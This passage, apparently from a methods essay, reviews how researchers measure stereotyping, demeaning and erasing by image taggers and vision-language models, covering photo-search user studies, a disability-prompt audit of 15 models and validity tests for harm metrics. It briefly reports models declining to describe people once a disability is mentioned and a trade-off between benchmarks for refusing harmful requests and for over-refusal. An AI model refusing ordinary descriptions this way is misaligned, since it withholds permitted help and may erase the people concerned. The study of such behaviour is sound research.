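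By that standard, Wang and colleagues chose fairly well. The count of missing people responds to erasing, and the list of insults responds to stereotyping through the weapon. The word lists and the search for *female* probably respond little to erasing, since a caption can't contain an insult about someone it doesn't mention. However, several of the techniques rely on WordNet and assume that each word has its most common meaning, so they treat a video game *controller* as an accountant. Averaging the metrics would not remove this shared error.

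Testing any of this would require many captioning systems, but Wang and colleagues used only one. The nearest evidence comes from language models. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings from a bias benchmark's gender questions agreed more with rankings from the same benchmark's race questions than with rankings from other benchmarks' tests of gender bias. In a wider comparison that included reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138).

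Weak agreement isn't always a fault. Desai and colleagues compare some concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not occur together. Demeaning may be one of these concepts, since a system that never uses a slur can still overlook people. If so, reporting the results separately, as Wang and colleagues do, makes more sense than combining them.

Separate results also show trade-offs. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on benchmarks for refusing too much, which researchers had designed to catch what the first kind misses. Captions can similarly be measured both for demeaning words and for missing people. As with the deleted *hijab* tag, a system that stopped mentioning people would do better on the first measure and much worse on the second, and an average of the two could stay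 the same. Wang and colleagues warn against designing a fix around one technique without using others to check it.

### Fifteen models and a disability in the prompt

Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) name their target differently in a more recent audit, *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*. They gave 15 models 200 realistic synthetic pictures of people at work and in everyday life. Each model described each picture once under a neutral prompt and nine more times with the prompt adding that the person may have a certain kind of disability, such as a hearing or mobility impairment. Because the picture stayed the same, any systematic change in the descriptions came from the added words.

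Three automatic scores recorded how often the second description was at least 5 per cent worse in sentiment, in respectfulness or in length, with longer counting as worse. A separate language model also compared the two descriptions and checked for four things:

- *Interpret* means that the second description speculates about the person's abilities or feelings.
- *Stereotype* means that it calls the person brave or inspiring because of the disability.
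- *Framing* means that it pities the person or reduces them to the disability.
- *Abstain* means that the model wholly or partly declined to describe the person.

The models date from 2024 and 2025. Four of them show the range of results, as percentages of the 1,800 comparisons for each model:

| | Interpret | Stereotype | Framing | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.7 |
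| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Aya Vision, open version | 75.3 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Panda and colleagues conclude that unsupported interpretation, rather than overt stereotyping, is the main form of disability bias in these models. That conclusion depends on their narrow definition of a stereotype. In their illustration, a neutral description shows a person working in a tidy office. When the prompt mentions mental health, the model describes the person as seemingly withdrawn and tense, and the dim lighting as a possible reflection of emotional strain. Under the criteria, this belongs mainly to *Interpret*. But the idea that people with mental health conditions are visibly struggling could well be a stereotype in the broader sense used for tagging. Many of the cases under *Interpret* may therefore be stereotyping in that sense.

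The stated target is "interpretive fidelity", meaning how closely a description keeps to what the picture shows. This is a property of the text, not a harm to anyone. Panda and colleagues explain why it matters, drawing on the UN convention on disability rights and on guidelines for journalists, and their definition of *Framing* is close to the harm of demeaning. They treat refusals as possible overblocking, but a model that describes a person but refuses once someone mentions Down's syndrome might also be erasing people who have it. Genetic and developmental conditions, which include Down's syndrome, had the lowest average for *Interpret* and the highest for *Abstain*, so a reader who looked only at *Interpret* would think the models handled this category best.

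The sentiment score is the hardest to connect to any harm. Given a question about a man in overalls who might have a hearing impairment, Mistral's model wrote that the picture showed no sign of one and that not everyone with hearing loss uses a visible device. The answer is careful and accurate, but its positive sentiment fell from 0.189 to 0.032, which counts as degradation. The published figures for this score also conflict. In the main results, GPT-4o's sentiment worsens in 86.3 per cent of comparisons, but in a check using the same 5 per cent threshold, it worsens in 29.4 per cent.

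The language model's judgements look more dependable, though it was not given the pictures and had to treat the neutral description as accurate. On a sample of 120 responses, all about visual impairment, its judgements agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.72 to 0.83). According to the abstract, the annotators who did this check had lived experience of disability. The appendix describes them as one person who had worked with accessibility technology and one sighted language researcher.

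Panda and colleagues then asked the models for factual, neutral descriptions without assumptions or stereotypes. The rate for *Interpret* fell in every model, from 94.3 to 31.9 per cent for Gemma and from 44.1 to 1.1 per cent for MiniCPM. But MiniCPM's respectfulness score worsened. It declined in 80.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 62.7 per cent before. If both scores measured the same harm, they should have improved together. An auditor using only one score would have concluded that the new prompt either clearly helped or made things worse, depending on the score.

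## Which photo search errors people find stereotypical or harmful

In the captioning study, a person who knows the stereotypes has to decide which wrong words reflect one. Researchers usually make that decision themselves. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public instead, in a series of studies on gender. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Katzman and colleagues' table.

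In the studies' scenario, someone searches a phone's photo app for *oven*, and some of the results contain no oven. Each of these is a false positive, a picture tagged with an object that isn't there. A metric that counts false positives weights them all equally, regardless of who is in the picture or what the object is. The studies tested whether people also see these errors as equivalent.

### Thirteen objects out of eighty

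In the first study, 80 Americans recruited online, half women and half men, judged the 80 kinds of object in COCO. Twenty people judged each kind, saying whether American society associates it with men, women, both or neither, regardless of their own beliefs.

More than half of the people asked saw a gender stereotype in 13 of the objects, including handbags and wine glasses for women, and ties and trucks for men. Nobody saw one in 18 others, such as carrots, traffic lights and keyboards. For the remaining 49, at least one person saw a stereotype, but no more than half did.

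The keyboard result conflicts with earlier research by Zhao and colleagues, who presented a model as reproducing stereotypes partly because it wrongly added *keyboard* and *mouse* to pictures of men. That error is still uneven, but these participants would not see the keyboards as stereotypical. Zhao and colleagues' metric for bias amplification also gets the direction of some associations wrong. Besides ovens, it treats wine glasses and potted plants as associated with men, while the participants associated all three with women.

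The figure of 13 depends on the majority threshold and on the judgments of small groups. If none of 20 people sees a stereotype in keyboards, the share of Americans who do could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise on Open Images, a larger collection with 600 kinds of object, using only ten judges per object, and 249 objects passed the threshold. If 40 per cent of the public see a stereotype in an object, there is about a one in six chance that at least six of ten judges will. A majority vote can also miss a stereotype that is familiar mainly to the people it targets.

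### Different reasons for the same association

Participants who marked an object as stereotypical also explained why and said whether they thought the stereotype was harmful. One of the researchers sorted the answers. Of these, 45 per cent simply described what people do, for example that women often carry handbags. Another 22 per cent referred to a role, such as women doing the cooking, and 11 per cent to a character trait, such as men lounging lazily in chairs.

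People could agree on an association and give different reasons for it. For the association between women and cats, they mentioned the "cat lady", the idea that women prefer cats to dogs, the belief that cats are feminine animals, and the use of "kitten" and "cougar" as names for women. A false *cat* tag on a picture of a woman might therefore suggest loneliness to one person and sexual availability to another.

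The reasons for calling a stereotype harmful varied as well:

- In 40 per cent of the answers, it shuts people out of something, as when others look down on a man for cooking dinner.
- In 26 per cent, it confines people to something, as when others expect a woman to cook dinner.
- In 13 per cent, it implies a bad trait, such as caring too much about looks.
- In 10 per cent, it demeans people. The example was *cow*, a common insult for women.

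The last reason affects how to interpret a metric. If a tagger wrongly applies *oven* to one picture of a woman and *cow* to another, an auditor might record both false positives as stereotyping. But *oven* repeats a belief about what women do, while *cow* is closer to calling the woman a name. In this case, an auditor can use the participants' explanations to distinguish stereotyping from demeaning, but can't do so from the error count or a vote on whether the object is stereotypical.

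These percentages are rough because one person sorted the answers and set aside the many that only repeated that the object was a stereotype.

### Beliefs and behaviour after one page of results

The next study measured what Wang and colleagues call pragmatic harm, a change for the worse in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. They distinguish this from experiential harm, the bad feelings that people report. Either could occur without the other. For example, a false tag might distress a woman without changing what anyone thinks of women.

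They compared three kinds of error:

- A stereotype-reinforcing error applies *oven* to a picture of a woman with no oven.
- A stereotype-violating error applies *oven* to a picture of a man with no oven.
- A neutral error applies *bowl* to a picture of a woman with no bowl.

Each of 600 participants saw one page of eight search results, with five correct pictures and three errors that a real vision model had made. The five correct pictures all contained both an oven and a bowl, so the researchers could turn the stereotype-reinforcing page into the neutral one by changing only the search word. Other participants saw a version with hair dryers in place of ovens and toothbrushes in place of bowls.

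After describing the page, participants tagged and captioned new pictures. The researchers chose this task because online workers like these often supply the labels used to train taggers. If the false *oven* results made people more likely to notice an oven beside a woman, the error could enter the next system's training data. Participants also estimated whether men or women use ovens more and who tends to be the homemaker, rated women's warmth and competence, and answered questions about their feelings towards women and about sexism.

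Contrary to the researchers' prediction, none of these measures showed a statistically significant difference between the three kinds of page after adjustment for the number of comparisons. Participants held stereotypical beliefs, but a page with three errors did not measurably strengthen them.

The result is weak evidence that such errors have no effect on beliefs. If 200 people saw each kind of page, the study had about a 50% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, and less after the adjustment. The participants also saw very few errors, while people use photo apps for years. Kay and colleagues found that search results could shift estimates of how many women work in a job, but the results in their study were direct, though false, evidence of that number. A false *oven* tag that the page marks as wrong gives no such evidence about who cooks. Wang and colleagues suspect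 that any pragmatic harm is too diffuse and slow for an experiment like this to detect, and recommend long-term observation.

### How much the errors bother people

To measure experiential harm, the researchers asked 100 people to rate how personally harmful they found each of the three kinds of error, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In a larger study, they then asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 60 objects from Open Images. Of these objects, 20 were stereotyped as men's, 20 were stereotyped as women's and 20 were neutral.

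The results are regression coefficients. Each coefficient (*b*) is here the average difference, in scale points, between the ratings of two kinds of error. A *b* of 0.62 means that people rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.62 points worse than neutral ones, or about 7 per cent of the length of the scale.

| Difference in rating | All participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing minus neutral, 100 people | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
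| Reinforcing minus violating, 100 people | 0.28 | 0.73 | −0.16 |
| Reinforcing minus neutral, 300 people | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcing minus violating, 300 people | −0.04 | 0.25 | −0.34 |

In the smaller study, the gap between reinforcing and neutral errors was clear among women but could have been due to chance among men. The 95 per cent interval for men ran from −0.23 to 0.59, so a real gap among men is also possible. The larger study found a small effect among men.

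The last row shows how an average can mislead. Women rated the reinforcing errors worse, while men rated the violating ones worse. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the two kinds of error seemed equally bad across all 300 people.

These effects are modest, and the study's design may have enlarged them. A participant who rates *oven* on women, *oven* on men and *bowl* on women can probably guess what the study is about and may answer accordingly. Participants also judged the errors as a pattern, which is more like reading a news story about a biased app than finding one odd result among their own photos.

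### Lipstick on men

To find out why some violating errors bothered people more, Wang and colleagues divided the 40 stereotyped objects into 13 that people wear, such as lipstick, necklaces and ties, and 27 that they don't, such as ovens and trucks. They had not planned this analysis, so it is more tentative than the others.

For objects that people don't wear, women rated reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse than violating ones, and men rated the two about the same. For wearable objects, both groups rated violating errors worse, women by about 0.2 points and men by almost a full point (calculated by adding up the coefficients). Wang and colleagues describe this as a reaction to items like lipstick on men. Nine of the 13 wearable items are stereotyped as women's, but the other four include ties and suits, so these figures also cover ties wrongly tagged on women.

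In an invented example, two taggers each process 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, none of which shows an oven. Tagger A wrongly applies *oven* to 40 pictures of women and 10 of men, and tagger B to 10 of women and 40 of men. Both have a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent (50/2,000) and a difference of three percentage points between the rates for women and men.

The errors reinforce the stereotype in 80 per cent of A's cases and 20 per cent of B's. If *d* is how much worse people rate a reinforcing error than a violating one, the average ratings of the two taggers' errors differ by:

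A − B = (0.80 − 0.20) × *d*

For *oven*, *d* is 0.49 among women, so they would rate A's errors 0.29 points worse on average. The same calculation works for two taggers that make the same numbers of errors with *lipstick*:

| A's average rating minus B's | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| *Oven* | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| *Lipstick* | −0.12 | −0.58 |

The figures are only illustrative, because they apply averages for many objects to just two. Still, the two taggers have the same error rate in every cell, and which one people find worse depends on the object and on who is asked. Raising the confidence threshold for a sensitive tag, as Google did for *gun*, would not solve this problem, because it makes the tag rarer regardless of who is in the picture.

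### When reported harm may express prejudice

To minimise reported harm, a developer would choose tagger B for *oven* and tagger A for *lipstick*. Choosing tagger A means accepting false *lipstick* tags on photos of women to avoid them on photos of men, which is itself stereotyping. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that reported harm can't be the only guide.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the men's ratings. One is "precarious manhood", the theory that men feel they must keep proving their masculinity and become anxious when something threatens it. The other is transphobia, in the form of hostility to people whose clothes or make-up seem not to match their gender. If either is correct, reducing these errors first would accommodate an intolerance that developers should not support, so Wang and colleagues would give such reports less weight. They would set the weight by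 considering who reports the harm and why.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, since it depends only on the possibility that some reports express prejudice. We don't know how many do, because the researchers did not measure attitudes to transgender people in this study. A man might dislike a *lipstick* tag for another reason, such as classmates having used the word to bully him. He would then be objecting to being demeaned, and it would be a mistake to discount his complaint. An auditor could ask participants for their reasons, as the researchers did for the COCO objects, or check whether the ratings rise with scores on an established transphobia scale.

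Prejudice can also lower a rating. Someone who thinks women belong in the kitchen may see nothing wrong with a false *oven* tag and rate it zero, and an average gives that zero the same weight as anyone else's nine. When participants specified who suffers from a stereotype, female participants named women 79 per cent of the time and male participants did so 67 per cent of the time, though the margins of error overlap.

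The choice of participants also limits the findings. All were Americans recruited online, and the survey platform allowed only "male" or "female", so the studies did not recruit non-binary people, who might well see *lipstick* on a man differently. Most of the people pictured in the search results were white, and the studies did not test stereotypes about race or age. People in other countries probably stereotype different objects. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 247 people classify associations made by language models and found that the harmful stereotypes were mostly specific to one language or shared within a cultural region.

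Replacing the participants with software would be cheaper but would lose much of this information. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from an object's name whether people would call it stereotypical, and even the best one made mistakes, such as failing to label *handbag* as stereotypical. Those classifiers used an old language model, but Le Jeune and colleagues found systematic blind spots in how recent models judge harm.

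### Is the harm in the output or in people's minds?

These studies measure beliefs and feelings, and so take up a criticism that Chien and Danks (2024) make in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*. They argue that most definitions of representational harm are "behaviorist", because those definitions refer only to what an observer can see, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They see the harm as changes in how people think and feel that may leave someone worse off, and treat visible behaviour only as evidence of those changes.

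One example is a lending system that marks an applicant as a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant has lost no money or opportunity, but may come to think less of themselves. In another, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of men. The answer might lead a girl to give up on the sport, make her more determined to succeed, or have no effect on her, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

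Chien and Danks give three main reasons for looking past behaviour:

- A definition based on skewed outputs leaves out how those outputs make society less equal, and so does not distinguish reflecting an inequality from causing one.
- Different changes of mind can lead to the same behaviour. Hostility between groups may result from stress, from pressure to conform or from a narrower view of one's options.
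- A negative association is not always wrong. Depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy accurately and help governments to design better policy.

Psychologists have questionnaires for many of these states of mind, including social anxiety and regret over decisions. But Chien and Danks acknowledge that a company can't survey people after every interaction, and that tracing a lasting effect to one conversation could take years or decades. They expect that developers will often have to rely on changes in behaviour instead, as indirect evidence of people's states of mind. An auditor would then have to make the same kind of inference as one who starts from a tagger's score, but with an extra step.

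The photo search experiments partly support Chien and Danks. Errors that look alike in the output affected people differently, and counting tags could not have revealed that difference. But if harm requires a change in somebody's mind, as an account based only on effects implies, then an error that nobody sees is harmless. False *oven* tags might not count as harmful either, since the study of 600 people found no sign that they spread harmful beliefs about women.

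Katzman and colleagues locate the harm in a tagger's part in upholding a hierarchy. On their view, a false *oven* tag can help uphold one even if its effect on any one viewer is too small to measure, much as a single advertisement can. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* proposes a compromise, in which the harm is a real-world effect but entrenching a hierarchy already counts as one when the system produces its output. The paper treats Chien and Danks's list of mental effects as a complement to its own list of system behaviours. The compromise explains how harm can occur when no viewer's beliefs have changed, but it also means that an experiment on viewers could never count against a claim that a hierarchy had been entrenched.

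Chien and Danks hold that some representational harms are morally permissible, so defining harm by its effect on people's minds doesn't settle what to do about it either. Suppose a system asked to show a computer scientist returns only white and Asian men, and its developers add women. Some men may then find it a little harder to picture themselves in the job. Chien and Danks would compare the new results with a "moral baseline", roughly what people are fairly entitled to, rather than with the results men were used to. Men were never entitled to be the only people shown, so removing that advantage may be justified even though it harms them.

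The same reasoning could apply to the *lipstick* tags, although Chien and Danks don't discuss them. A man's distress at the tag would be a real harm, but it would count for little if nobody is entitled to have lipstick associated only with women. He might still be entitled not to have an app expose him to ridicule, so his reason for objecting would matter here too.

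## What an explicit statement of the harm must contain

Katzman and colleagues recommend in one sentence that researchers state which harm they want to measure, but they don't describe what the statement should contain. Naming the harm is not enough. In the photo search studies, people who saw the same association between women and cats had quite different beliefs in mind, so an auditor who wrote only "stereotyping" would not specify which belief the metric should detect.

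### From a broad idea to a number

*Position* adapts a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for measurement in the social sciences. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as *demeaning*.
- The systematized concept is the explicit definition that researchers adopt for one purpose, including the observable signs they will look for.
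- The instruments are the classifiers, instructions to annotators and scoring rules that produce the numbers. A metric for image tagging belongs here.
- The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Systematization is the step from the first level to the second. In the worked example, which concerns text that demeans people, researchers first choose the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then look in linguistics and social psychology for forms of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They define one count for each form and a total of those counts. They decide who will do the counting only after that, and could choose sociolinguists, members of the groups or online workers.

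Defining the harm separately from the instrument that measures it lets more people criticise the definition. People with disabilities, for example, might point out without reading any code that the list of forms the harm takes leaves out calling them "inspirational". Only someone who checks the instrument will find a bug that drops one of the counts from the total. Researchers have to consider both kinds of fault when they interpret a bad score.

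Many researchers go straight from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, gave online workers only general definitions of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts. An auditor of image taggers faces the same question with *nurse*, since most nurses are women. As *Position* observes, researchers who already think about their assumptions should need little extra effort to write them down.

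### Harms as things a system does with words

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* defines these harms by what a speaker does with words, the second of three levels distinguished by the philosopher J. L. Austin. The first is the words themselves, and the third is the effects that follow. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters a string of words, makes a request, and may cause someone to pass the salt. Because software has no intentions, the paper defines what a system does by how a human reader would take its words.

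On this account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and the harm is their effect in the world. Each kind of act has several patterns. For example, saying "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" is an act of erasing, and its pattern is denying that a group exists.

The paper's case study sorts the harms in three earlier lists into acts and effects. Chien and Danks's list contains only effects, while a 2021 list by Su Lin Blodgett contains both. One item on Blodgett's list, alienation, means denying that a socially meaningful category matters. The paper treats this as a pattern of erasing, which is an act. Another item, people's reduced ability to take part in public debate, is an effect. Counting outputs cannot measure it, so researchers would have to study how people behave over time.

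The third list is Katzman and colleagues' own. They had argued that imposing identity tags on people can lead to stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. The paper reverses the order, so that a system first does something, such as describing a person as a member of a group, and the person loses the chance to self-identify as a result.

The distinction between acts and effects is useful in a statement of harm because an auditor who draws it has to specify what the metric measures. The number of women a tagger labels *girl* is a count of acts, and it doesn't show whether those labels lead anyone to take women less seriously.

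The case study sorts concepts and contains no measurements. The researchers expect their patterns to help annotators agree, but they did not test this. Some boundaries between types of harm also remain unclear. In their table, they classify praising a group as brave in the face of adversity as demeaning, but in a footnote they give inspirational stories about disabled people as an example of stereotyping. Panda and colleagues counted such praise as stereotyping in their audit of vision-language models. An auditor who adopts the taxonomy would still have to decide whether to count it as demeaning or stereotyping.

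### What carries over to a single tag

The researchers suggest in a footnote that tags could be treated as generated language. Elsewhere they acknowledge that they did not account for images, and that other uses of the framework may require analysing propositions (the claims made) instead of words. A tagger makes a claim through the word and the picture together, so the tag *gorilla* on a photograph of two friends amounts to "these are gorillas".

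On this reading, several patterns of demeaning, including slurs, apply easily to image tags. Tagging people as *gorilla* compares them to animals, and tagging a portrait of a congresswoman as *girl* treats an adult as a child, which the taxonomy also lists under demeaning.

Stereotyping is harder to carry over from sentences to image tags. The paper classes "Women are terrible at math" as stereotyping, but "Sally is terrible at math" as a harm to an individual at most, because the second sentence doesn't connect Sally's failings with her being a woman and may simply be true. The tag *nurse* on a photograph of a female doctor resembles the sentence about Sally. It is false about one person but isn't a claim about women in general. The stereotype becomes visible only when the tagger makes this mistake much more often for women than for men. Unlike a statement about slurs, a statement about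 stereotyping by a tagger therefore usually needs a comparison between groups.

Omissions are even harder to classify. When a tagger leaves out *menorah*, the auditor has no statement to classify, unlike when someone says that bisexuality doesn't exist. The auditor has to treat the whole list of tags as a description and compare it with a better one, as the six-part definition of erasure also requires.

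### What practitioners find missing

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems based on large language models. No more than two of them used any one publicly available instrument. All 12 had rejected instruments that were not specific enough to their system or its users, and seven had found that the concept being measured lacked a clear definition.

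One participant examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples merely contained gendered keywords. The same participant described getting a number and then having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Other participants put off measuring a harm if they had no plan for reducing it.

Harvey and colleagues recommend publishing the systematized definition with the instrument, along with typical scores on known datasets and an explanation of what a score of 0.3 or 0.8 means. The same advice applies to taggers, since a gap of 0.18 in the tag *doctor* is hard to act on without knowing what other taggers score on the same pictures. A better statement would not remove every obstacle, because some participants in their study couldn't use public tools due to security rules or data licences, and some had no time to look for them.

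The interviews show which problems occur but not how common they are. The researchers sent cold emails to 73 people and interviewed one of them. They found the other participants in other ways, and they suspect that people who had struggled with public instruments were more willing to talk.

### The same metric for different people and uses

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, from July 2025, examines why a metric that suits one setting may mislead in another. It analyses three metrics for stereotypes in generated text:

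- *Marked Persons* counts the words that set descriptions of a marginalised group apart from descriptions of a dominant one.
- *Counterfactual Sentiment Bias* changes one detail in a prompt, such as a person's job or country, and compares the emotional tone of the results.
- *Psycholinguistic Norms* looks up the emotional associations of each word in a list that psychologists have scored.

For each metric, the analysis identifies the harm, the features of people that should make no difference to how a system treats them (*s*), and the features that may justify a difference (*d*). A system is fair in this sense if the distribution *F* of harms and benefits is the same for any two groups with the same *d*:

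F(· | *s*, *d*) = F(· | *s*′, *d*)

The comparison of men and women in suits had this form, with gender as *s* and wearing a suit as *d*. None of the three text metrics specifies *d*. If a model writes a gloomier story about a janitor than about an office worker, the difference counts as unfairness under these metrics, even though it might reflect janitors' worse pay and longer hours.

The statement must also say how and where the system will be used. The analysis suggests that dwelling on people's physical features is more troubling in a writing assistant for young people than in a healthcare tool, where equal care is the priority. Similarly, a gender gap in the tag *hairstyle* matters less in a hairdresser's photo library than in a newspaper's archive of politicians. *Marked Persons* also needs a dominant group for comparison, and in some countries it may be unclear which group that is.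 These arguments rest on examples, since the analysis does not run the metrics on different populations.

It also passes on a template for stating what to measure: an amount of some concept, in certain instances, from a certain population. An auditor could fill this in as "the average rate of stereotyping in the tags on photographs from a newspaper's archive". This statement names the population but leaves out why the tags would stereotype anyone and what else could produce the same number.

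### Why a stated intention is not enough

A researcher could include every required element in the statement and still be wrong. For example, they could claim that counting *hairstyle* tags measures erasing even if it doesn't. According to the July 2025 analysis, following its own framework does not guarantee a valid measurement.

A metric can't fail a test of validity until someone has stated what it is meant to measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) makes this point about questionnaires. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. This tendency, called acquiescence, spoils the results for most testers, but some testers want to measure it. Similarly, a metric that rises when the tag *person* goes missing is faulty if it was meant to detect stereotyping, but may be working properly if it was meant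 to detect erasing.

In Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, harms can take the place of psychological traits. An invented example uses two harms to women and two methods, and runs all four metrics on 40 taggers:

- *Stereotyping, frequency* is how much more often men get job tags than women doing the same jobs.
- *Stereotyping, alteration* is how often a job tag disappears when an editor changes the worker in a picture from a man to a woman.
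- *Erasing, frequency* is how much more often men get the tag *person*.
- *Erasing, alteration* is how often *person* disappears after the same edit.

The table gives three possible sets of correlations:

| Pair of metrics | In common | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping by both methods | Harm | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Erasing by both methods | Harm | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
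| Both harms by frequency | Method | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Both harms by alteration | Method | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Stereotyping by frequency, erasing by alteration | Neither | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Erasing by frequency, stereotyping by alteration | Neither | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. Correlations between measures of the same trait should be well above zero, higher than those in the "neither" rows, and higher than those in the "method" rows. The relations between traits should also follow the same pattern whatever the method, and checking this would take at least three harms.

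Result 1 meets the first three conditions and supports the claim that the metrics separate stereotyping from erasing. Result 2 refutes it, because the scores depend mostly on how the auditor ran the test. In result 3, the metrics for each harm agree well with each other, but they agree just as well with the metrics for the other harm. Each metric may respond to both harms, or taggers that stereotype women may also tend to erase them. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations, but either way the auditor has no evidence that the metrics separate the harms.

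Psychologists have rejected a test on these grounds. In data from 1936, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used a different kind of task. The data therefore did not show that the social test measured anything the general test did not.

Forty taggers are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.62 would run from about 0.38 to 0.78, and around 0.35 from 0.04 to 0.60. Random error also lowers correlations, so two noisy metrics can look distinct when they measure the same thing. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) correct for this error and turn the conditions into formal statistical tests. But their technique requires several measures for every combination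 of trait and method, and they demonstrate it on 18,047 students, far more than the number of taggers anyone could assemble.

### A test for a single metric

Coston's test of an intended outcome against a forbidden one, from January 2026, avoids the need for several metrics and many systems. It takes an algorithm's score for each case and calibrates it separately for each outcome, converting it into a probability. It then calculates for each case *i*:

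Δᵢ = error in predicting the forbidden outcome − error in predicting the intended outcome

The algorithm passes if the differences are positive and larger than chance would explain. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an algorithm can predict the intended outcome badly and still predict it better than the forbidden one.

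Coston tried a version with several intended outcomes on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but failed when it was race. Race was the best predicted of four outcomes for 91 per cent of students.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 per cent of the students were white. Calibration would turn even a useless score into a probability of 0.93 that each student is white, with an average error (log loss) of about 0.25. The same score would have an error of 0.69 when predicting whether a student's grades were above or below the median, so it would appear to predict race better than grades. The original model probably does track race, since it ranked a random white student above a random non-white one 89 per cent of the time, and its equivalent figure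 for the measures of success was at most 76 per cent. But a second model, trained to hide race, also failed the test even though its predictions correlated less with race than with any measure of success. The high proportion of white students may explain that failure.

An auditor could adapt the test to tags by having people judge whether the tags on each picture stereotype anyone (the intended outcome) and whether they erase anyone (the forbidden outcome). The two harms would have to be equally common in the sample. If 5 per cent of the pictures involved stereotyping and half involved erasing, a stereotyping metric with random scores would pass, because its average error would be 0.20 for stereotyping and 0.69 for erasing.

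The adapted test would work for metrics that score each picture separately, such as a search for forbidden tags, but not for the gap in the tag *doctor*, which has a single value for each tagger. Any disagreement among the judges about what counts as stereotyping would also affect the test's results.

### A completed statement

In the hospital example, the tagger applied *doctor* to 36 of 40 male doctors and 18 of 40 female doctors, a gap of 0.45. An auditor who suspected stereotyping could have written the following statement before running the tagger. Writing it afterwards would let the auditor choose whichever harm best fitted the results.

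| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Group | Women who work as doctors, going by what they report about their own gender and job |
| Population and use | Staff photographs in a hospital's library, which journalists search |
| Harm | Stereotyping, by repeating the belief that men are doctors and women are nurses |
| Why the tags cause it | A search for *doctor* returns mostly men, while female doctors appear under *nurse* |
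| Comparison | The share of female doctors tagged *nurse* and not *doctor*, minus the same share of male doctors, in photographs with similar clothing, equipment and lighting |

The statement also has to list the rival explanations and the evidence that would exclude each one:

- *Poor service.* The tagger may simply do worse on the women's photographs. This is unlikely if it recognises stethoscopes and beds equally well in both sets.
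- *Erasing.* The tagger may fail to recognise women as medical staff at all. The auditor can exclude this if women and men go without a medical job tag equally often, and without the tag *person* equally often.
- *Demeaning.* Some doctors may take *nurse* as a slight. The auditor can ask female doctors what the tag implies. If they mention assumptions about women's work but no lack of respect, demeaning is less likely.
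- *Reifying.* A vocabulary without gender tags excludes the plainest form. The auditor can't exclude reifying altogether, because a tagger that treats women differently must be responding to something visible.

Suppose 16 of the 22 women and one of the four men whom the tagger missed received *nurse*. The stated comparison then gives 16/40 − 1/40 = 0.375, which accounts for most of the original gap and supports a claim of stereotyping. The other six women and three men received neither tag. That difference of 7.5 percentage points might reflect erasure or chance. The auditor would need about 275 doctors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.
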